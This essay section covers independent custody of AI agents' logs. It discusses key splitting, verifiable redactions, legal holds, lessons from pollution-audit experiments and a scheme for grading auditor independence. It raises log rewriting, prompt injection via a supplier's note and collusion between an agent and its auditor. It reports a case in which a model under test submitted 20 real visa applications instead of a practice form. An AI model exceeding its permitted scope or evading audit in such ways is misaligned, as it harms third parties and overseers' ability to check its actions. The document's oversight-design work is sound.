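In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve them without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) therefore directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

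OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who connect their software to its models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The Decoder reported that some companies saw the longer storage as a possible breach of contract.

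The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. Months of deleted chats, mostly from people with no part in the lawsuit, therefore stayed with OpenAI, where a small legal and security team could open them.

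The publishers did not receive those chats. They fought over a separate sample of 20 million conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. OpenAI offered to search the sample for relevant chats instead of handing it all over, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order to produce everything. By then OpenAI had delivered a first version. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". In January 2026, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

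In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They allege that it deleted billions of conversations, some of them after Wang's order, and replaced over a million in the sample because it had deleted the originals. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In early November, the two sides were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

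Keeping everything affected many bystanders and gave the publishers little they could use. This happened partly because OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it could not preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' work. The publishers now say it had the tools to do so. A court that believes such a statement has to choose between keeping everything and losing evidence. With an agent's log, a court can avoid that choice if every entry is labeled with the event type, date and supplier. It could then order the furniture maker to keep only the entries for payments and account changes that involve Larch Timber.

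### Fingerprints and full copies

A custodian that stores only fingerprints, like halo-record's witness, holds almost no private data but cannot supply a missing text. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a fingerprint does not give anyone the text or its decryption key. The operator and its verifiers need a separate agreement on access to these.

| What the custodian holds | If the firm deletes its own log | If the firm refuses to help | If a thief breaks into the archive |
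|---|---|---|---|
| fingerprints | the text is gone | nobody else can read the text | the thief learns very little |
| an encrypted copy, with the only key at the firm | the copy survives | nobody else can read the copy | the thief cannot read the copy |
| a readable copy | the copy survives | the custodian can release it | the thief can read everything |

Someone who has the fingerprint of a short value can work out the value by trying every possibility. For example, if an entry's fingerprint covers only the sum paid, and that sum is at most 100,000 euros, an ordinary computer can fingerprint all ten million possible sums, counting cents, within a minute and find the match. The usual remedy is to combine the value with a long random number, called a salt, before computing the fingerprint. The firm keeps the salt with the original and releases it only to people who are allowed to check the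 value.

Oswal describes a way to give an outside service slightly more than a fingerprint. The firm's software fingerprints the full details of an action before removing anything. It then sends some fields unchanged, sends others in a less revealing form (such as only the domain of an email address) and holds back the rest. The firm can later change which fields it reveals without invalidating old fingerprints.

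The choice of fields determines what the service can detect. For payments, one of Oswal's less revealing fields shows whether the payee is on the firm's approved list. On 4 March it would have shown "yes", because Larch Timber was an approved supplier. A field recording whether the account had changed since the last payment would have exposed the problem without revealing any account number.

The firm's own software also computes the fingerprint, so the firm could submit a false one. Oswal finds this tolerable partly because the firm would be forging evidence about itself. That does little to reassure Larch Timber, since a firm with something to hide may want to forge such evidence.

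### Splitting the key

An encrypted copy in an outside archive survives if the firm deletes its log, but someone has to hold the key. The firm could refuse to use it. If the custodian held it, the custodian's staff could read every client's records. Splitting the key among several parties avoids both problems. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and small numbers are enough to show how it works:

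1. A program picks a new key for a log entry, say 42, and encrypts the entry with it.
2. It picks a random step, say 7. The operator's share is the key plus one step (49), the custodian's is the key plus two steps (56), and the regulator's is the key plus three steps (63).
3. It sends the encrypted entry to the custodian and each share to its holder, then erases the key and the step.

To open the entry, the custodian and the regulator compare 56 with 63 and see that the step is 7. The custodian's share is two steps above the key, so the key is 56 - 14 = 42. The operator and the regulator could do the same with 49 and 63, which are two steps apart. With only 56, the custodian can't tell, for example, whether the key is 42 and the step is 7, or the key is 50 and the step is 3. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share fits every possible key equally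 well.

Opening a record takes any two of the three shares, so the furniture maker cannot block the opening of entry 2, and neither the custodian nor the regulator can browse the archive alone. If one party loses its share, the other two can still open the record. The firm still has its own working log for daily use.

If the scheme required all three shares, the furniture maker could block any opening by withholding its own. In general, when opening a record takes k of n shares, blocking it takes at least n - k + 1 holders, because that leaves only k - 1 shares.

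| Parties (n) | Needed to open (k) | Needed to block (n - k + 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | any party can read the record alone |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | no party can read or block alone |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | every party has a veto |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | even two parties together can neither read nor block |

With a fixed number of parties, a higher k makes it harder to read the record secretly and easier to block access to it. Adding parties can make both harder, but only if they are independent. If the furniture maker's contract let it give orders to the custodian, the furniture maker would control two of the three shares and could keep the record closed.

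A two-of-three scheme could also fail Larch Timber if the regulator had no interest in a dispute over 8,400 euros. The custodian could not open the record alone, and the furniture maker could refuse to use its share. The agreement should therefore oblige the regulator to use its share when a court orders it, or give that share to an arbitrator who handles such disputes.

The firm's program might also encrypt nonsense or hand out false shares, and nobody would notice until a dispute. The custodian and the regulator should therefore open a few randomly chosen entries each year and compare them with the fingerprints. These checks expose a little private data, but without them the archive would be weak evidence.

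Each entry should be encrypted with its own key, so that unlocking the entry for 4 March does not also unlock the rest of the year. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key, and warn that anyone who obtains that key, perhaps by subpoena, can read the whole batch. *TRUST* (2026) encrypts each step of an agent's reasoning separately. An auditor gets keys only for the assigned step and the steps that led directly to it, so that no auditor can reconstruct the full reasoning and use it to train a competing model.

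This approach would suit the model's written reasoning. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues omits that reasoning, partly for reasons of privacy and intellectual property, but this loses evidence of what the agent knew. Encrypting the reasoning under a separate key, so that more parties are needed to unlock it, would be a better compromise.

Outsiders can run some checks without holding a decryption key. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes an outside service that scores an agent's proposed actions while they remain encrypted. The user's side prepares and encrypts the data, then decrypts the score and decides whether to proceed. This protects a firm that wants an outside opinion, but it does not help a verifier who distrusts the firm, because the firm controls the input and sees the result first.

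### Redactions that a reader can check

Once somebody opens a record, parts of it may still need to stay hidden. An ordinary black bar asks the reader to trust whoever drew it, as readers of the METR and Redwood report had to trust the investigators about OpenAI's redactions. Emirdag proposes attaching a redaction receipt to each hidden field. For the payment to the thief, it might look like this:

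```
field:             send_payment, account number
original's hash:   c41f...
policy:            hide-bank-details-2
time:              2026-03-04 09:21:44
```

Larch Timber can compute the fingerprint of its own account number and see that it differs from the one in the receipt, so the money went to another account. The furniture maker does not have to reveal which account. *Mandato* (2026) likewise stores fingerprints of sensitive values, so a firm can reveal a value later without keeping everybody's personal data in the log.

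Emirdag's receipt has no field for a salt, so a reader could guess short redacted values, such as sums of money. It also identifies the policy behind a redaction but doesn't show that the policy was reasonable. Adding nineteen billion receipts to OpenAI's first delivery would not have made it more usable, so someone other than the operator must be able to overrule excessive redactions.

### Who may read a record, and who has read it

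US law lets investigators use cockpit audio that the public may not hear, and agent records could have similar limits for different readers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that each reader's version should use the same identifier for an action and lead back to one source record. Otherwise the auditor and Larch Timber might receive contradictory summaries with no way to tell which is right.

| Reader | What it could see of 4 March |
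|---|---|
| Larch Timber | changes to its own details, payments in its name, and a contact for complaints |
| external auditor | all payments, approvals and account changes, with staff names |
| investigator after an incident | the same, plus emails and the model's reasoning |
| custodian | labels, times and encrypted text |

The parties should agree on these views before any dispute. If the furniture maker could define Larch Timber's view after the complaint arrived, it could exclude entry 2.

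The custodian also needs watching, because an employee there might look up a competitor's timber prices. It should log every time someone opens an entry, recording who read it, which entry it was and why. Split keys make this log easier to check, since each party that contributes a share can keep its own list of openings. If the regulator's list includes an opening that the custodian's does not, one of them should explain the difference. The furniture maker should normally be told of each opening too, though an investigator may need to delay the notice.

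### Deleting a record by destroying its key

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes immutable records and deletion as "in direct conflict". Nobody can delete a person's data from an immutable log, even if that person asks.

If an entry is encrypted, destroying every copy of its key makes it unreadable, even though the encrypted text remains. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also deletes the encrypted text once it is older than the retention period. The hash chain still verifies because it covers fingerprints of the content, not the encrypted text. The system adds the deletion to the chain as a new entry, so an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

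With split keys, deleting a record takes as many parties as blocking access to it. The key cannot be recovered once fewer than k shares remain, so n - k + 1 parties have to destroy theirs. In the two-of-three scheme, the furniture maker cannot erase entry 2 by destroying only its own share. To fulfil an employee's legitimate deletion request, it needs the custodian or the regulator to destroy a share as well, and it must also delete its own readable copy.

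Lawyers may dispute whether destroying the key counts as deletion. A fingerprint can still relate to a person, especially if someone could guess the value it was computed from, and a forgotten backup of the key would make the data readable again. Salts make such guesses harder to confirm if the firm destroys them along with the key.

### Deletion dates and legal holds

Privacy law does not require a company to destroy evidence on demand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, except for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep or that is needed to bring or defend legal claims. The regulation also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that OpenAI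 would not collect so much data if it really cared about privacy.

A retention limit and a legal hold can satisfy both duties. The limit sets a normal deletion date for each type of record, and the hold suspends deletion for particular records while a dispute lasts. For the furniture maker, they could work like this:

1. The harness gives each entry a deletion date when it writes it, say three years for payments, approvals and account changes, and six months for the text of routine emails.
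2. Larch Timber complains on 13 April. The custodian immediately suspends deletion of every entry labelled with Larch Timber's name, and of the emails and approvals linked to those entries.
3. The hold lapses after 60 days unless a court, a regulator or both sides extend it.
4. When the hold ends, each entry returns to its normal deletion date. If that date has passed, the parties destroy their shares of the key.

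If Moreau left the firm in May and asked it to erase her data, the firm could delete her routine emails but would have to keep her approval of the 8,400 euros.

The custodian should be able to start a hold without the furniture maker's consent. A complaint from someone named in the record is enough reason for a short hold, because a hold only stops the parties from destroying keys. Nobody has to read the entries until a court or regulator decides that Larch Timber's complaint justifies opening them.

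## Which outside body could hold the records

The furniture maker's custodian would sometimes have to freeze or open records against the firm's wishes. If the firm had chosen the custodian and paid its fees, the firm could replace it with a more compliant one. Seven kinds of outsider might hold the records instead: a customer, the model's developer, a commercial archive, an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a standing investigation board. No trial seems to have compared them for AI agents, but economists have measured what happens when factories and local governments lose control of the evidence about pollution.

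### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years:

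- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a common pool, not the factory, paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements

At factories that kept the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. An audit there often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors probably never took them. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to give a false pass. The same auditors also gave fewer false passes under the new arrangement than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Factories under the new arrangement responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,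 with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

Gujarat already required auditors to have relevant degrees and a certificate, and it barred audit firms from inspecting the same factory more than three years in a row. These safeguards had not produced honest readings while the factories paid the auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Roughly three in ten factories in both groups submitted no audit at all, and many escaped punishment. In a separate trial, Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly, perhaps because several more steps were still needed before any penalty. A custodian with perfect records would likewise achieve little if nobody acted on them.

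The engineers could repeat a measurement because a factory usually still runs the same process a week later. Nobody can repeat an agent's actions this way, so rechecking them would require a record kept by a second writer.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Local governments in China used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials' promotions depended partly on pollution targets, so they had a reason to leave out the dirtiest hours or report lower numbers. From about 2012, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time and published them every hour.

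In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across) from just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. The stations kept the same PM10 equipment, and cities switched on different dates, so neither new instruments nor a single spell of bad weather could explain a general jump in the readings.

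Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the change, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump, which suggests that air quality had not changed and the earlier reports had been too low. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the change separately for 74 cities and found significant underreporting in 33. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results, though they found a jump in the satellite data for one subsample that was too small to matter.

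After automation, local governments could no longer edit or withhold readings, but they still ran the stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton into the equipment. Others cleaned the air near the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) that pollution next to automated monitors fell 3.2% relative to areas farther away.

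An operator could respond to outside custody in similar ways. If the furniture maker's database sent every change of account to an archive, the firm could no longer delete the entry, but a manager could keep some suppliers' details in a spreadsheet.

### Monitors who wanted other work

In 2016 the Chinese government went further and transferred the air-monitoring stations from the cities to six private companies. It selected and paid the companies itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat had done with auditors. But the companies could still sell other services to the cities whose air they monitored.

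*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities began giving more contracts to the company assigned to monitor their air. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite data showed no change. The paper estimates that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities. The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

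Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, raises three good objections. A city may hire the company that already runs its stations for convenience. The satellite data are also too coarse to distinguish tampering from moving a polluter a few kilometres away from a monitor. And even if cities did buy leniency through contracts, a contract costs more than hosing down a monitor, so the reform made cheating more expensive. Collusion did happen at least once. In Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including monitoring company staff, over tampering that had lowered readings by 30% to 50%.

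A custodian of agents' records should do no other business with the companies it monitors. An archive that also sold accounting software to a furniture maker would have a reason to keep that company happy, even if someone else paid for the archive.

### Grading an auditor's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way to grade how independent an audit of an AI agent is. They use three scales from 0 to 3:

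| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent or the people who run it | the same model, tools and hosting | the agent's own account |
| 1 | another team in the same organisation | a different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | logs that the agent's provider controls |
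| 2 | a separate organisation that the audited firm pays | at most the same cloud | signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | someone whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | no shared AI component, or checks by ordinary software | records from an attested program |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed an auditor who used the audited firm's own model and relied on the agent's account of itself, the audit would get 3, 0 and 0, for an overall grade of 0.

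The technology scale covers a risk that ordinary rules on auditors do not. Many auditors now use AI agents, and two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The forged email that fooled the invoice agent would probably fool an auditing agent from the same model family. METR and Redwood had this problem when they used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Their investigation would probably score 2 for control, 1 for technology and 1 for evidence.

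The evidence grade depends on which kinds of tampering a verifier could detect:

| Tampering | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent edits its record | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the operator rewrites the log | no | no | yes | yes |
| the agent's provider rewrites the log after sealing | no | no | yes | yes |
| the provider invents entries before sealing | no | no | no | yes |
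| someone breaks into the trusted hardware | no | no | no | no |

If an employee of the furniture maker deleted entry 2, an auditor would need grade 2 evidence to notice. No grade of evidence would help an auditor detect an event that nobody recorded.

### What different audits would catch

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an agent that checks purchase orders, invoices and delivery notes, much like the furniture maker's. They consider four faults that the agent has missed or that someone has hidden, and calculate how likely an audit is to find and report each one:

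```
chance = chance that the auditor reports the fault
         × chance that the auditor notices it
         (or 0 if the fault left no usable evidence)
```

The chance of reporting is 0%, 60%, 90% or 100%, depending on who controls the auditor. The chance of noticing is normally 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% or 85.9%, depending on the technology. For an internal team with an auditing agent from the same model family, the chance of both noticing and reporting is 60% × 9.9%, or 5.9%.

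The 9.9% assumes that a reviewer misses one fault in ten and that, when the reviewer runs on the same model family as the audited agent, 90% of its misses have the same cause as the agent's. The reviewer therefore misses about 90% of the faults the agent has already missed.

| Audit | Three grades | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice with a changed payee | Operator rewrites the log | Agent and auditor secretly cooperate |
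|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| regulator's appointee, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| internal team, different technology, attested logs | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
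| proposed minimum for high-risk agents | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% |
| outside firm, different technology, attested logs | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| regulator's appointee, different technology, attested logs | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

The 100% figures depend on the assumption that a regulator's appointee reports everything it finds. In the model, the auditor always notices mismatched invoices and rewritten logs, because ordinary software can match invoices exactly and a witness exposes a rewritten log.

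These percentages come from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a deployed agent, and other plausible values give different results. The internal team's 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the best technology grade helps less than they assumed, the worst result for the regulator's appointee falls from 85.9% to 50.9%. The model also ignores false alarms and anything the human auditors might find themselves.

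The zeros for audits with ordinary logs do not depend on those choices. If the operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, even a very independent auditor will find no evidence of the change. A law that gives a company an outside auditor but leaves the company in sole control of its logs could therefore produce an expensive audit that misses the most deliberate misconduct.

### The objection to taking the lowest grade

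Taking the lowest grade makes sense if somebody is trying to get an undeserved clean report, because they need to defeat only one part of the audit. They could influence the auditor, exploit a shared blind spot or alter the evidence.

However, a 1 on one scale may be much worse than a 1 on another. Two audits in the table have an overall grade of 1, but the internal team with different technology and attested logs has at least a 51.6% chance of catching each fault, while the regulator's appointee with ordinary logs has no chance of catching two of them. The internal team's lowest chance of catching a fault is also higher than that of the proposed minimum for high-risk agents, which has an overall grade of 2.

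Ghanem and Al-Bander found that multiplying the three grades predicts an audit's worst result slightly better than taking the lowest, but they keep the lowest because it is easy to read and shows which part is weakest. Averaging would be much worse, because across all 64 possible combinations of grades it overstated an audit's strength 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to publish all three grades, and a verifier should pay more attention to those than to the summary.

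The scale for control should also take into account any other money that passes between the auditor and the audited party. In the Chinese case, the central government appointed and paid the monitoring companies, which would earn them a 3, but the cities apparently still influenced them through other contracts.

### How the candidates compare

Agent builders have paid more attention to logging than to outside checks, at least in public. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only four clearly showed an independent checker. The table below compares candidates that might fill that gap.

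| Candidate | Incentive | Access | Skill | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer | protect its own money | its own transactions, and whatever its contract provides | often low | ignores harm to others |
| model's developer | defend its model | the model's inputs and outputs | high | hides the model's faults |
| commercial custodian | keep its clients | whatever the operator or its systems deposit | good at storage, not necessarily at investigation | favours the firm that pays |
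| auditor | earn fees and protect its reputation | whatever its appointment allows | high in finance, less certain for AI | favours the firm that pays |
| insurer | pay fewer claims | whatever the policy requires | good at pricing risk | uses the records against claimants |
| regulator | enforce the law and avoid blame | legal powers | depends on its budget | acts slowly or for political reasons |
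| investigation board | explain what went wrong | legal powers, if a law grants them | potentially high | arrives late and sees only major incidents |

### Customers and developers

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) want organisations that adopt agents to demand access to incident logs, independent assessment and clear retention rules before they sign a contract. "Auditability should not depend on vendor goodwill," they write. If the furniture maker rented its agent from a software platform, it could use such terms to keep its own copy of the log, which the platform could not erase.

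Such a customer can hold only some of the records. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a firm that deploys somebody else's model can collect the prompts, tool calls and stored documents after an incident, but not the model itself. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get even that much. In the dispute with Larch Timber, the furniture maker is the monitored party, so its copy is the one that needs checking.

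The model's developer may already have a copy of what the model received and produced. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers store complete activity logs for a set period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. The developer and the operator should then be ready to give investigators fuller logs than they put in an incident report. Some customers have agreements that forbid the developer to keep anything, and the paper suggests limiting which customers can get such an agreement.

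The developer is a useful second writer of the invoice agent's log because it has no stake in whether the furniture maker telephoned Larch Timber, but it would be a poor sole custodian because the log may also reflect badly on its model.

### Archives, auditors and insurers

Emirdag and Kuan have each proposed a version of the commercial custodian. A company whose main business is storing other firms' records is better equipped to hold them than the IT department of a company such as a furniture maker. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* adds that a timeline in tamper-evident storage can help establish when an organisation detected an incident. Regulators would need that date because reporting deadlines usually start from it.

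The results from Gujarat suggest how to keep such a company honest. Operators could pay into a common pool, an outside body could assign the custodians, and somebody could regularly ask each custodian for a few randomly chosen records. A custodian that had lost or altered one would lose money or its licence.

Auditors have a stronger claim to examine records than to store them. They usually arrive months after the event, so someone else has to keep the records until then. An auditor that also ran the archive would have to report its own failure whenever a record was missing. Under both the proposed FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, the developer hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

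Insurers are the least explored option. Ghanem and Al-Bander list them among the third parties that could appoint an independent auditor. An insurer can make good records a condition of cover, which gives it influence over firms that no AI law applies to. But whether it benefits from a particular entry depends on the policy. If the furniture maker is insured against claims from its suppliers, the insurer would benefit if Entry 2 disappeared, because that entry would help Larch Timber prove such a claim. If the firm is instead insured against theft, and the policy requires a phone call before any change of account, the log could give the insurer a reason not to pay. An insurer should therefore require its clients to use an outside custodian, but should not be that custodian.

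### Regulators and investigation boards

A regulator does not depend on the operator for business, and the law can give it access to the records. But current law often leaves investigations to the company. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to investigate its own incidents but does not specifically require it to report the results. The Act also creates a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about dangerous general-purpose models. However, *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel has no power of its own to compel access or make the office act. The same paper cites a 2026 proposal from The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, for a legal right of access to incident data.

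A permanent investigation board would separate explaining an incident from punishing those responsible, as aviation does. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) describes a proposal in Congress for such a body. The United States has already tried one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 but could not compel companies to cooperate. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. A board for AI would need the power to demand evidence and legal protection for its members against dismissal during an investigation.

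Even a strong board would receive the records only after an incident. If the operator had kept the only copy until then, the important entries could already be missing. Another custodian therefore needs to hold the records from the moment the agent writes them.

### A custodian for the invoice agent

For the furniture maker, a commercial custodian is probably the best choice. The records are small and cheap to store, and a dispute over 8,400 euros will rarely interest a regulator or an investigation board. The work mostly requires ordinary bookkeeping skills.

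Such a custodian could also be fairly independent of any one firm. If it had 1,000 clients of equal size, the furniture maker would provide 0.1% of its income. The custodian would have little reason to risk its reputation for that amount, especially if its fees came from a common pool and it sold the furniture maker nothing else. A payment network could approve the custodians and collect the fees, because it already sets rules for many banks and their customers.

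The supplier database should send its records directly and immediately to the custodian, as with the Chinese air monitors. If the record of the 09:14 change of account had to pass through the harness first, the harness could omit it. The custodian could encrypt the records and give the firm and an arbitrator separate shares of the key. Larch Timber could then ask the arbitrator to open the relevant entries without waiting for the furniture maker to agree.

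### A custodian for a developer's research agents

AI companies also use agents internally to write code, run experiments and test new models. The developer is then also the operator, so its copy of the model's replies is no longer held by an outsider. Many of the agents' actions never leave the company's computers, so there may be no bank or supplier with a record of them.

When such an action reaches an outsider, that outsider may see very little of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The department's website had received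 the applications, but only Anthropic had the records of what the model was trying to do. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, which a less candid company might not have done.

The White House's AI task force has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. That department also buys AI systems, so it may not be a good place to keep evidence against its suppliers.

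A commercial custodian would be much less independent here than in the furniture maker's case, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. If six of them provided equal shares of a custodian's income, losing one would cut that income by about 17%, which could threaten the business. The custodian would also need the skill and computing power to search very long transcripts, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

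A public body with legal powers is therefore a better candidate to hold research agents' records. The records could stay at the laboratory in storage that the developer cannot erase, while the public body keeps the fingerprints and a share of the key. After a serious incident, an investigation board would take custody of a full copy. Copying every record to a government archive might be unwise, because the transcripts may reveal how to build an unreleased model and the archive would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

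Someone also has to look at the records before an incident. According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. They would have far better access than OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Limiting how long they serve would help, though a similar limit did little in Gujarat while the factories paid the auditors. The evaluators' salaries should come from a common pool, and the public body should decide who goes to which laboratory.

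If a government's own agencies run the research agents, a court or legislature could hold one of the key shares, so that the agency under investigation could not keep the records closed by giving orders to the regulator.
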